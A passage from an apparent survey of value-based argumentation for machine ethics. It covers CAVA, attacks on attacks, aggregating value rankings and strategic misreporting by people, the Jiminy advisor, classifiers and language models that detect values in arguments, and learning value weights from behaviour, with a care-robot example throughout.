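On just the three attacks that McKinlay and colleagues list for dry weather, Dung's rules would accept A3 as well as A1, because A1 attacks A4, the only attacker of A3. The sprinkler's explanation for coming on would then include its water use, which makes no sense as an appeal to conservation. CAVA rejects A3, which is a possible benefit. With all six attacks, however, A1 attacks A3 directly, and Dung's rules also accept only A1. Preferences are transitive, so in a hierarchy this simple, an argument that beats A3's attacker also beats A3, and reinstatement has no effect.

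The loss is greater where facts are in dispute. The care robot can tell the doctor because d, the on-call line, defends a against c, the doctor's absence. Neither c nor d could be an argument in CAVA, since neither recommends an option, so a designer would have to turn them into contexts. One context, active when the doctor is away, would record that telling brings no advice tonight. A second, active when the doctor is away and the on-call line is open, would record that it does. The second would override the first because it is more specific, which has the same effect as reinstatement.

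But the explanation is worse, because the chain behind the robot's decision would go from telling the doctor to getting advice tonight to safety, without mentioning the doctor's absence or the on-call line. A patient who doubted that anyone would answer the phone could not object within the framework. If someone added factual arguments to CAVA and kept the present rule, a would be rejected as soon as c appeared, because a does not itself attack c.

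Gorgias also requires an acceptable argument to attack all its attackers, but its arguments are sets of rules that can grow. When pork and chicken are both cheap, the arguments for buying them attack each other. In winter, the argument for pork can add the rule that favours pork in winter, and the argument for chicken then cannot counter it. A CAVA argument is a fixed chain, so it cannot be strengthened in this way. Van der Weide and colleagues, from whom CAVA takes its perspectives, kept Dung's notion of defence.

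### As much as possible, or enough

McKinlay and colleagues describe CAVA as a model of one agent's values and leave negotiation between agents and the merging of their values to future work. They have not yet implemented CAVA in software. They also acknowledge that their test of acceptability favours whichever available option serves a value best, whereas people often settle for one that is good enough.

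If the sprinkler measured soil moisture as a percentage and preferred more to less, a setting that reached 61% would beat one that reached 60%, however much extra water it used. van der Weide and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. If a buyer ranks cost above a central location, the argument from cost favours a suburban house even if it is only one dollar cheaper than a central one. To remedy this, they suggest measuring the distance between outcomes. They also have a separate argument scheme for goals that are merely satisfactory, such as a house of at least 60 square metres for a buyer who is content with that size now. CAVA has no counterpart to this scheme, although the thresholds that Montes and colleagues propose would serve the same purpose.

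A designer can approximate "good enough" by giving a feature only a few states, as the example does by recording only whether the garden is watered. But if the sprinkler could run for either five minutes or all night, and both left the garden watered, CAVA would rate the two runs as equally good because functioning would override conservation. Removing the ranking worked in the rain, but it would not work here, because leaving the sprinkler off would become credulously acceptable for the sake of conservation and no option would be sceptically acceptable. To choose the shorter run, CAVA would need a rule that compares options on the next value when they tie on a higher one.

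## Whose ranking counts: arguing about rankings and combining those of several people

Both a VAF and CAVA need someone to supply preferences between values before reasoning starts. If a care robot tells the doctor about a missed pill because safety ranks first, the patient may reply that autonomy should rank first and give a reason. Neither framework can represent that reply, because the patient can challenge the arguments but not the ranking used to decide between them.

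### Arguments that attack attacks

Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, open the ranking to argument by letting an argument attack an attack. In their example, two people discuss the weather in London. One expects a dry day because the BBC forecasts sunshine, and the other expects rain because CNN forecasts it, so the two arguments attack each other. The first person adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, which cancels the attack from CNN's forecast on the BBC's, and the BBC's forecast wins. The second replies that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. The claims about trustworthiness and accuracy attack each other, but the preference for statistics over instinct cancels the attack on the claim about accuracy, so CNN's forecast wins.

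An extended argumentation framework adds a third part to Dung's pair:

EAF = (AR, attacks, D)

D contains pairs of the form (z, (x, y)), which mean that z attacks the attack from x to y. Relative to a set S of arguments, x defeats y if x attacks y and no member of S attacks that attack. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends on which arguments are in S, whereas in a VAF the audience fixes this in advance. If x and y attack each other, an argument that attacks the attack from x to y and one that attacks the attack from y to x express contradictory preferences, so the definition requires those two arguments to attack each other.

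For the care robot, suppose the doctor and the patient each give a reason for a ranking:

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | Put safety first, because missing this drug can cause a stroke. | the attack from b to a, and r₂ |
| r₂ | Put autonomy first, because the patient understands the risk and may choose to take it. | the attack from a to b, and r₁ |

The framework has two preferred extensions, {a, d, r₁} and {b, d, r₂}. The dilemma between telling the doctor (a) and keeping the matter private (b) is now a dilemma between two reasons for ranking values. This is progress because people can argue about those reasons. The doctor might add the argument r₃, that a risk of permanent harm outweighs a wish about one evening. It cancels the attack from r₂ to r₁, which leaves {a, d, r₁, r₃} as the only preferred extension. The patient might then point out that the doctor replaced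 the drug with a vitamin supplement last week. This argument attacks r₁ directly, and if nobody can answer it, the robot keeps the matter private.

Unlike a fixed ranking, a ranking defended this way can change with the facts of the case. But r₃ needs a defence too, and the patient could attack it with an argument about which kinds of reason should prevail. Modgil and Bench-Capon allow for additional levels of such arguments. In practice the argument ends when someone runs out of replies, which puts a tired or confused patient at a disadvantage.

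### Rewriting the result as an ordinary framework

Programs written for Dung's frameworks cannot read attacks on attacks, so Modgil and Bench-Capon translate them. For every attack from x to y, they add two arguments, "x is not accepted" (written not-x) and "x defeats y". They then replace the single arrow with a chain:

x → not-x → "x defeats y" → y

Any argument that attacked the attack from x to y now attacks the argument "x defeats y". The mutual attack between a and b becomes a loop of six arguments, which r₁ and r₂ attack from outside:

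a → not-a → "a defeats b" → b → not-b → "b defeats a" → a

r₁ → "b defeats a"

r₂ → "a defeats b"

If the robot accepts a, it must reject not-a. The argument "a defeats b" then stands unless r₂ removes it. When the graph includes r₃ but not yet the patient's reply about the vitamin supplement, the rewritten version has 19 arguments instead of seven. Its only preferred extension contains a, d, r₁ and r₃, as before, plus six of the added arguments.

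Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that this rewriting is sound and complete for frameworks arranged in levels. An original argument belongs to some preferred extension of the extended framework exactly when it belongs to some preferred extension of the rewritten one, and the same holds for belonging to every preferred extension. The proof requires ordinary attacks to stay within a level and attacks on attacks to come from the level immediately above. The care robot's framework meets this condition, with a to d on the lowest level, r₁ and r₂ on the next, and r₃ at the top. The theorem doesn't cover a framework in which one argument attacks both the proposal to tell the doctor and a reason for ranking safety first.

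The same method can represent every audience in a single graph. Each total ranking becomes an argument on the third level, and these arguments all attack one another. An argument is then objectively acceptable exactly when it belongs to every preferred extension, and subjectively acceptable exactly when it belongs to at least one. The graph needs one argument for every possible ranking, so it is impractical for more than a few values.

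### How a ranking can emerge from a dialogue

Searle objected to treating preferences as an input, since people usually form them while working out what to do. Modgil and Bench-Capon show how this could happen in a two-player game on the rewritten graph. A proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent attacks it, and they continue taking turns. Neither may use an argument that conflicts with their own commitments, but a player may withdraw a move if another line of defence is available.

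They use the cycle from the insulin dispute, replacement → ownership → need → replacement, in which need has the value life and the other two have the value property. The proponent defends need:

| Turn | Proponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | need | "ownership defeats need" |
| 2 | life ranks above property | property ranks above life |
| 3 | withdraws the ranking and plays not-ownership | ownership |
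| 4 | "replacement defeats ownership" | not-replacement |
| 5 | replacement | no move left |

The opponent's only reply would be "need defeats replacement". But the opponent is committed to the claim that property ranks above life, and that claim attacks the reply. The proponent therefore wins without committing to any ranking. This is the right result, because need is acceptable whichever value ranks first. In earlier games for VAFs, the proponent had to choose a ranking even in this case.

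Ownership is acceptable only if life ranks above property, so a proponent who defends it ends the game committed to that ranking. The opponent does not have to agree with it. The game produces only the ranking that the proponent must accept to defend a particular argument, and this ranking covers only the values that mattered to the defence.

A care robot could use such a game to find out when it needs to ask about values. If there is no on-call line, someone defending b can win by pointing out that the doctor cannot act before tomorrow. If there is one, whoever defends b has to rank autonomy above safety, and whoever defends a has to do the reverse. However, people may claim a ranking because it helps them win the game rather than because they hold it.

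### Merging the rankings or merging the graphs

Suppose the dialogue ends with the patient, the doctor and the patient's daughter still holding different rankings. All three already accept the objectively acceptable arguments, so they need a further procedure only for the rest. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) compare two ways of reaching a collective view, assuming that nobody ranks two values equally. One is to merge the rankings and apply the result to the VAF. The other is to work out which attacks succeed for each person and merge the resulting defeat graphs.

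Majority voting can fail on both routes. Suppose we ignore the facts about who can act tonight and give the robot three options. It can tell the doctor (a, for safety), keep the matter private (b, for autonomy) or tell the daughter (f, for openness within the family). Each option attacks the other two.

| Person | Ranking, highest first | Successful attacks | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | safety, autonomy, openness | a → b, a → f, b → f | a |
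| Patient | autonomy, openness, safety | b → f, b → a, f → a | b |
| Daughter | openness, safety, autonomy | f → a, f → b, a → b | f |

Two of the three rank safety above autonomy, two rank autonomy above openness, and two rank openness above safety. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, so they do not form a ranking. Voting on attacks gives a circle as well:

a → b → f → a

The only preferred extension of this graph is empty, so the group has no answer even though each person has a clear one. The robot also could not explain the graph by naming a ranking, because no ranking produces it.

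The Borda rule avoids the circle. It gives a value one point for every value below it in each person's ranking and adds up the points. Here all three values get three points, so a tie-breaking rule has to decide. An alphabetical rule, for example, would arbitrarily put autonomy first, and the robot would keep the matter private.

### What each route preserves

Merging rankings always produces a graph that some ranking can explain, provided that the merging rule produces a ranking. Its weakness is that the result can depend on preferences that made no difference to anyone's own view. Lisowski and colleagues use a debate about banning diesel cars:

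| Argument | Content | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban diesel cars. | environment | none |
| B | Artisans cannot afford to replace theirs. | fairness | A |
| C | The city can subsidise electric cars for artisans. | fairness | B |
| D | Electric cars need too many charging stations. | infrastructure | A |
| E | The city can build some. | infrastructure | D |
| F | There is no money for extra costs. | economy | C, E, G |
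| G | Health matters more than the economy. | environment | F |

Three experts rank the values, highest first:

- Expert 1: economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment.
- Expert 2: economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure.
- Expert 3: fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure.

Under the Borda rule, economy gets 7 points, fairness 5, environment 4 and infrastructure 2. The lack of money then rules out the subsidy, so the artisans' objection stands and the group rejects the ban. A majority vote on the attacks gives the same graph. Experts 2 and 3, a majority of the group, would each accept the ban, but the group rejects it because their reasons differ. Expert 2 ranks environment above fairness and infrastructure, so both objections to the ban fail. Expert 3 ranks fairness above economy, so the lack of money doesn't rule out the subsidy, which answers the artisans' objection.

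Suppose that Expert 2 swaps the bottom two values, fairness and infrastructure. No argument with one of these values attacks an argument with the other, so Expert 2's defeat graph stays the same. But fairness loses a point and ties with environment at 4. Lisowski and colleagues break the tie in favour of environment, which makes the artisans' objection fail. The group now accepts the ban, although no expert's view of any argument has changed.

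This problem is hard to avoid. A merging rule is unanimous if it keeps every preference that all participants share, and independent if the group's order of two values depends only on how people order those two. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, any rule with both properties is a dictatorship, meaning it always copies one person's ranking. Lisowski and colleagues show that only independent rules are sure to give the same collective graph whenever the individual graphs are the same, so a unanimous rule without a dictator cannot guarantee this. The problem disappears if there are at most two values, or if every pair of values meets in at least one attack, because each person's graph then determines every preference that can affect the collective graph. The three options for the care robot meet the second condition, but the majority preference among them is still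 cyclic, so the condition doesn't remove Arrow's difficulty.

Merging graphs lets people keep their rankings private. The usual method is a quota rule, which keeps an attack if a fixed share of the group considers it successful. Such rules treat all participants alike, and extra support for an attack never causes its removal. But no quota rule guarantees that the merged graph could come from a ranking, even if every participant's graph does. Lisowski and colleagues use Arrow's theorem to show that any graph-merging rule with this guarantee must be dictatorial or give up unanimity or independence. Choosing the graph of one representative participant provides the guarantee, but the other graphs then affect only which one is chosen.

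They also propose a combined method that starts from each person's defeat graph, recovers a ranking that would explain it, merges the recovered rankings and applies the merged ranking to the VAF.

| | Merge rankings | Merge graphs by quota | Combined route |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must disclose their rankings | yes | no | no |
| Some ranking always explains the result | yes | no | yes |
| The same individual graphs always give the same result | not in general | yes | yes, once the designer fixes the VAF and how to recover rankings |

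If the rule that merges the rankings satisfies unanimity, anonymity (treating all participants alike) or independence, the combined route does too. Its drawback is that several rankings can explain the same graph, so the designer has to choose one. In the diesel debate, one possible ranking for Expert 2 leads to a ban and another does not, and nothing in Expert 2's graph favours either. Where the choice matters, the system could ask the expert, who would then give up some privacy.

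### When it pays to misreport a ranking

People who know how a group combines its rankings may misreport their own. Suppose the doctor ranks safety first, then autonomy, cost and convenience, while the patient and the daughter both put autonomy first, then safety, cost and convenience. The Borda rule gives autonomy 8 points and safety 7, so the robot keeps the missed pill private. But if the doctor claims to rank autonomy last, its score falls to 6 and the robot tells the doctor. Cost and convenience are irrelevant to the dispute, but including them lets the doctor lower autonomy's score by ranking them above it.

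Lisowski (2018), in *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, studies such manipulation when each participant cares only about whether the group accepts one decisive argument. He proves that any rule that can be manipulated in an ordinary vote can also be manipulated here. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that this includes every rule for three or more values that lets any value come first and doesn't let one person alone choose the top value.

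Letting one person dictate the top value does not always prevent manipulation, because whether an argument is accepted can depend on the order of the lower values. In Lisowski's example, one person fixes the top value and points decide the order of the others. Another participant wants one of the lower values to beat a second, which leads it by 6 points to 5. By moving the leading value from second place to last in their own ranking, this participant cuts its score to 4 and gets the desired verdict on the argument.

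Merging graphs instead of rankings does not prevent manipulation. A graph-merging rule that always produces a graph explained by some strict ranking can be manipulated exactly when a corresponding rule for rankings can. Manipulation is impossible, however, when the decisive argument has the same status under every ranking. For example, without the on-call line, neither the doctor nor the patient could gain anything by lying about values, because the robot would keep the matter private under every ranking.

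Lisowski sees computational difficulty as some protection against lying. If working out a successful lie is NP-hard for a voting rule, it is also NP-hard when the rule merges rankings of values. An example is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. The protection is stronger in disputes over many values, since with only five, a dishonest relative who knew the other rankings could try all 120 possible rankings. For a small group, a better precaution is to vote only on the values that affect the outcome of the dispute. If those are just safety and autonomy, nobody can gain by lying in a majority vote.

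### The Jiminy advisor

The 2023 version of *The Jiminy Advisor* combines people's norms and arguments instead of their rankings. Each stakeholder in a device, such as its user, its manufacturer or the law, supplies a set of norms in advance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that the device cannot message the stakeholders for their views because it may have to decide in real time.

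The advisor can look for a recommendation without contradictory obligations at four levels. The running example is a smart speaker in Norway that overhears signs of a grave danger to society. The user's norms require the speaker to protect privacy but also to report such a danger. The manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without permission when it detects a danger, and legal norms require it to comply with the law.

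| Level | Method | Result for the smart speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluate each stakeholder's arguments separately. | The three stakeholders' obligations all conflict. |
| 2 | Put all the arguments into one graph. | Either collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy. |
| 3 | Pool the norms, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. | Three incompatible sets of obligations remain. |
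| 4 | Apply rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the situation. | Comply with the law and with data-protection rules, and report the danger. |

Pooling the norms adds a conflict here. The manufacturer's norms count being registered in Norway as doing business there, and the law requires anyone doing business there to follow the EU's data-protection regulation. Together these norms create an obligation that neither stakeholder's norms produced alone and that conflicts with collecting data without permission. In a variation, the law instead permits businesses in Norway not to protect privacy in this case. Permissions override obligations in this system, so the new argument removes the conflict and the advisor doesn't need the fourth level.

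Pooling norms could help a care robot in a similar way. Suppose the care home's norms count a missed heart drug as an emergency, and the patient's own norms permit the robot to break a confidence in an emergency. Together, these norms produce an argument that overrides the patient's request for privacy, without anyone ranking safety above autonomy. The patient may object that one missed dose is not an emergency. *The Jiminy Advisor* notes that such objections may arise and suggests that stakeholders in sensitive applications could agree to stop at the earliest level that resolves the conflict.

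At the fourth level, the speaker follows three rules. The law takes priority over the manufacturer if the device collects data. The law also takes priority over the user if there is a critical danger, but the user takes priority over the law if there is none. The resulting recommendation is to follow data-protection rules while refusing to protect the user's privacy. This counts as consistent only because the designers did not list the two as conflicting.

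The rules may leave a conflict unresolved or contradict one another. In that case, *The Jiminy Advisor* suggests either letting the device choose freely or passing on the obligations from as many extensions as possible without contradiction. It leaves the choice between these two options to the application.

An earlier design used a ranking of values for the last step. In *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and has to decide whether to call the police. One preferred extension supports calling them and serves legality and health. The other opposes it and serves health, responsibility, privacy, autonomy and the interests of customers. The ranking puts legality first and health last. If the house compares the highest-ranked value in each set, it calls the police. If it compares the lowest-ranked, the two extensions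 tie, because health belongs to both. Liao and colleagues assume the ranking is given, so the design does not show how the family, the manufacturer and the law would agree on it.

The University of Luxembourg, where two of the designers work, now calls the 2023 system "Autonomous Jiminy" and mentions a later one called "Dialogue Jiminy".

### Why a merging rule does not make its outcome legitimate

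Saying that the robot applied the Borda rule correctly would not tell the patient why the doctor's and the daughter's rankings should affect what happens to private information. The theorems about merging show which properties a rule can combine, but not which matter most in a sickroom. Someone has to decide whether to give up independence or accept a dictator, and that decision needs a moral or political justification.

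For some questions, a dictator may even be appropriate. A competent adult can usually refuse a treatment even if everyone else disagrees, so a two-to-one vote would be a poor reason to override the patient. If the pills treated an infectious disease, other people would have a stronger claim to be heard. Anonymity is therefore questionable here, though it seems fair in an election, because the people involved have unequal stakes.

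The Jiminy proposal is based on the view that everyone affected by a device's moral behaviour should have a say, and that no single stakeholder should define what is moral for it. It therefore rejects both majority voting and a fixed order of stakeholders. It also prevents stakeholders from using their own disputed view of the facts to trigger a rule that favours them. But it takes the priority rules as given. Whoever wrote the rule that the law outranks the user in a critical danger settled the smart speaker's dilemma in advance. A manufacturer could write such rules in its own favour without violating any condition of the formal system.

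Consent could supply some of the missing authority. A patient might agree on admission that the robot will report two consecutive missed doses of a heart drug but keep a single missed dose private. That agreement would give the patient a reason to accept the report, even while disliking it, and no property of a voting rule could provide that reason. But the patient's consent doesn't bind the daughter, who never gave hers, and it carries little weight if the patient did not understand the rule or could not refuse it.

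Attacks on attacks could also represent this dispute in the graph. "The patient's ranking should prevail, because it is the patient's body" would be an argument for preferring one audience to another, and the doctor could reply to it. The robot could then report why it gave one person's ranking more weight, and others could challenge the reason. Someone outside the graph would still have to decide who may add arguments and when the debate ends. The members of VALAWAI hold that humans must decide on a system's values, but that principle does not specify which human should decide when a patient, a doctor and a daughter disagree.

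## Obtaining arguments, value labels and rankings from people and text

A care robot needs a graph to apply its values to, whoever chooses those values. A VAF requires arguments, the attacks between them, a value label for each argument and a ranking of the values. Researchers have usually written all four by hand. That works for a single case, such as one skipped pill, but a robot that meets new situations every day would have to get at least some of these inputs from what people say and do.

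### Finding the arguments and the attacks

A designer can derive arguments from a model of the robot's actions or from a set of norms. Without either, the arguments have to come from speech or writing, where people leave much unsaid. For *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) took 50 arguments from editorials on a pan-African news site. They could often copy the premises word for word, but most of the conclusions were implicit, so they had to piece them together from several sentences. Similarly, a patient might say only that the doctor is away until tomorrow. To turn this into argument c, someone has to add that telling the doctor would therefore achieve nothing.

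Language models can do part of this work. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on sentences about topics such as abortion, cloning and gun control. Each sentence argues for a position, argues against it or makes no argument, and the model classified between 70% and 80% of them correctly. On abortion, changing the prompt lowered its accuracy from 79% to 71%.

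Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not identify which arguments attack which. It would put a and d on the side of telling the doctor, and b and c on the other side. If a program then made every argument attack both arguments on the opposite side, the graph would have eight attacks instead of four. Because the facts c and d would now attack each other, {a, d} and {b, c} would both be preferred extensions whether safety or autonomy ranked first, and the robot would face a dilemma that ranking the values could not settle.

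The number of possible attacks also grows quickly with the number of arguments. Four arguments form 12 ordered pairs, and 20 form 380. A program that judged 95% of pairs correctly would make about 19 mistakes on those 380, though many might not affect the verdict.

### Detecting the values behind arguments

Kiesel and colleagues built the first dataset for identifying the values behind arguments, partly so that programs could apply frameworks such as Bench-Capon's on a large scale. It contains 5,270 arguments, 95% of them from the United States. Its 54 values, most of them from Schwartz's work, include having good health and choosing one's own goals, and fall into 20 broader categories. Three crowdworkers compared each argument with every value. They imagined someone asking the speaker "Why is that good?" and judged whether the speaker might cite the value in reply. Their agreement was 0.49,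 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of distinguishing 54 values.

Researchers score classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of correct labels that the classifier finds). They average F1 over all the values, so rare values count as much as common ones. Kiesel and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on their dataset. BERT found only 19% of the correct labels for the 54 values, and 40% of the labels it assigned were correct. It did much better on a few values, such as good health, where its F1 was 0.81.

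*Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments* (Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert, 2025), presented at the 2024 VALE workshop, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, on the same arguments. The researchers gave it instructions without training it for the task. It did almost as well as BERT, but its answers changed with the wording and order of the prompt.

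Later tests use about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, labelled with the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), Yeste and Rosso got their best score by combining several trained classifiers. Much of the gain came from adjusting the probability at which a classifier assigns a label, which alone raised a standard classifier's score from 0.28 to 0.315. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), they compared trained classifiers with three language models that received no training examples. The trained classifier that scored best received the surrounding document and short descriptions of values along with each sentence.

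| Texts | Number of values | Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US arguments | 54 | every value assigned to every argument | 0.16 |
| US arguments | 54 | BERT, trained | 0.25 |
| US arguments | 54 | GPT-3.5-turbo, best prompt | 0.23 |
| US arguments | 20 | BERT, trained | 0.34 |
| US arguments | 20 | GPT-3.5-turbo, best prompt | 0.34 |
| news and manifestos | 19 | best language model without training | 0.24 |
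| news and manifestos | 19 | trained classifier with document and value descriptions | 0.31 |
| news and manifestos | 19 | several trained classifiers combined | 0.33 |

The scores for the two kinds of text are not directly comparable. The untrained language models in the 2026 comparison were open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, and Yeste and Rosso treat these models' scores as a minimum. The strongest current models may do considerably better.

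How well models label values also depends heavily on how fine the categories are. Moral foundations theory uses a few broad ones, such as care and fairness. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) found that leading language models applied these about as well as the best human annotators, with far fewer misses and slightly more false alarms. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used two GPT-4.1 models to detect Schwartz's values and to decide whether a text encourages or discourages acting on them. Their agreement with human annotators, again corrected for chance, was about 0.62. Two humans reached 0.75 when detecting the values.

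A classifier can mistake the topic of a sentence for the value behind it. In an example from *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, a commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The classifier correctly detected the value of following rules, but when Yeste and Rosso added a description of societal security to its input, it wrongly assigned that value too.

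Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite, so some labelling mistakes are worse than others. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, adjusted a classifier's output to favour neighbouring values and penalise opposite ones. The labels then fitted the circle better, while F1 stayed about the same. Using a circle with the values in random order did not improve the fit.

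### When people read different values into the same argument

Annotators can disagree about which values an argument expresses without any of them being mistaken. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, cite the argument that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas to politics, which one annotator linked to universalism and another to achievement and personal security. The researchers trained a model to predict such disagreements directly, with an F1 of 0.80. Predicting each annotator's labels and then comparing them scored at most 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing.

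Annotators disagree less about care and fairness than about authority and purity. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found that modelling each annotator's perspective improved F1 by about 20% for authority and 19% for purity, but only 10% for care and 7% for fairness.

A basic VAF cannot represent such differences, because all audiences share the same value labels. If the patient thinks telling the doctor serves the doctor's convenience and the doctor thinks it serves safety, they may rank the two values the same way and still reach different verdicts. If the robot predicts a disagreement, it could ask both of them which value they think the argument promotes.

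Labels in the datasets also mean something different from labels in a VAF. Kiesel and colleagues told annotators to expect between one and five values per argument, whereas a VAF assigns exactly one to each argument. The tests with 19 values record only whether a sentence expresses a value, not whether it presents the value as attained or constrained. "We must give up some privacy to stay safe" therefore counts as expressing privacy, although the argument appeals to safety. *Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) uses language models to judge whether an action promotes or undermines a value, which is closer to what a VAF requires.

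### How one mistake changes the verdict

None of these lists of values includes truth, the label for factual arguments. About half of the news and manifesto sentences express no value, but a program that treats every unlabelled argument as factual could include arguments whose values the classifier missed. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, a classifier that only had to detect whether a sentence expressed any value reached an F1 of about 0.73.

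The table shows what happens to the care robot when exactly one input is wrong. The correct graph is d → c → a ⇄ b, and truth ranks first throughout.

| Mistake | Safety over autonomy | Autonomy over safety |
|---|---|---|
| none | {a, d} | {b, d} |
| b gets the label "safety" | {a, d} or {b, d} | {a, d} or {b, d} |
| a gets the label "obedience to rules", which ranks last | {b, d} | {b, d} |
| a gets no label and counts as a fact | {a, d} | {a, d} |
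| d gets the label "safety" | {b, c, d} | {b, c, d} |
| the attack from d to c is missing | {b, c, d} | {b, c, d} |
| the attack from a to b is missing | {a, b, d} | {b, d} |
| the attack from c to a is missing | {a, d} | {b, d} |

A classifier could easily label d with safety because an on-call medical line concerns safety, but d is a fact and should be labelled with truth. With the wrong label, d's attack on c fails because truth ranks above safety. Then c, the doctor's absence, defeats a, the argument for telling the doctor, and a robot that ranks safety first keeps the missed pill private. Leaving out the attack from d to c has the same effect, but leaving out the attack from c to a changes nothing, because d defeats c anyway.

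Four of these mistakes also create a false consensus. If d has the wrong label, every audience accepts b, so the system would wrongly report that the ranking of safety and autonomy makes no difference. Consulting more audiences would not expose the mistake, because they would all use the same wrong label.

A designer can look for weak points by changing one label or attack at a time and recalculating the verdict, which is quick for a single ranking. A person then needs to check only the inputs that changed the verdict. This method does not find arguments that nobody has entered.

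### Learning a ranking from preferences and behaviour

The simplest way to obtain a ranking is to ask people for it, but they may find it hard to rank abstract values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a two-step method to infer the ranking from choices.

The first step learns what each value means in practice. Experts compare two courses of action, x and y, with respect to one value, and state how strongly they favour one. If A(x) measures how well x agrees with the value, the strength of the preference for x is:

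exp A(x) / (exp A(x) + exp A(y))

A strength of 0.5 means that x and y fit the value equally well, and a strength near 1 means that x fits it much better. A neural network adjusts its estimates of A until they reproduce the experts' answers. The experts have to say how much better one option is, because the second step combines several values and a large gain on one can outweigh a small loss on another.

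The second step estimates how much each value matters to a particular person using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the person chooses by a weighted sum of the values. The program starts with arbitrary weights and computes how someone with those weights would behave. It compares this predicted behaviour with how often the person takes each action in each situation, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

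Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives even at great risk). In Roadworld, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network. The agents' true weights were known, so the researchers could check the estimates against them.

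| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to learn each value's meaning | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Preferences that the learned meanings reproduce, given the true weights | over 98% | 100% |
| Largest average error in a recovered weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| Preferences that the learned meanings and weights reproduce | over 99% | at least 95% |

Few care homes could collect thousands of expert comparisons. The simulations were also easier than real life because the program had access to the agents' complete decision rules, whereas in a home it would have only a sample of the patient's behavior.

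### Why the same behaviour can fit several rankings

The program reproduced the Roadworld drivers' routes even where it got their weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It overestimated the weight of sustainability because roads with low fuel consumption also tend to be fast, so a driver who wants to save time usually saves fuel as well.

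In the extreme case, every route has the same score s for both values. With weights w₁ and w₂, the total is:

w₁s + w₂s = (w₁ + w₂)s

Only the sum of the weights affects the choices, so weights of 0.6 and 0.1 lead to the same choices as 0.1 and 0.6, although they rank the values in opposite orders. To tell these rankings apart, the program needs observations of choices in which the two values favour different options, rather than more observations of the same kind.

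The same applies to the skipped pill. Without the on-call line, both rankings lead to silence, so an observer could watch a nurse stay silent on a hundred such evenings without learning how the nurse ranks safety and autonomy. One evening with the line open would be more informative, though the nurse might still stay silent because of a busy shift. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume people choose by their values and consider other factors only to break ties. Under that assumption, a patient who keeps forgetting pills would look like one who cares little about safety.

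Converting the learned weights into a ranking for a VAF can introduce another error. In an example from the same paper, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2:

city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver takes the highway. A VAF that ranked efficiency above sustainability would favor the city route, because a ranking doesn't record how much better the highway is for sustainability. The weights also depend on the units of measurement. If the designer recorded time in units a tenth as long, the efficiency scores would become ten times larger and efficiency's weight would fall from 2 to 0.2, below sustainability's weight of 1, but the driver's choices would stay the same. A designer who wants a ranking should therefore check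 it against the person's choices instead of inferring it from the weights.

Estimating a separate value system for every resident of a care home would take a lot of data. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) assumes that members of a society largely agree on what values mean but differ in how important they find them. It learns a limited number of value systems and assigns each person to one. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. Sharing value systems reduces the data needed, but a new resident assigned to the wrong one would get the wrong ranking of values.

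### Placing a framework beside a language model

A single language model could find the arguments, label them, talk to the patient and control the robot. Adding an argumentation framework to such a system is not enough to explain the robot's behavior.

Suppose the language model chooses the robot's action, the framework separately calculates a verdict, and both results are to tell the doctor. The framework's reason is that safety ranks above autonomy, but the model may have chosen to tell the doctor only because most of the examples in its prompt ended with a report. The framework's reason would then explain its own verdict but not the robot's action.

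Even if people and language models often agree, they may reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares their ethical judgements separately from the principles they select to justify them. Asking a language model for its reasons is also unreliable. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* concerns cases in which a model's reasoning fails to bring its actions into line with its values.

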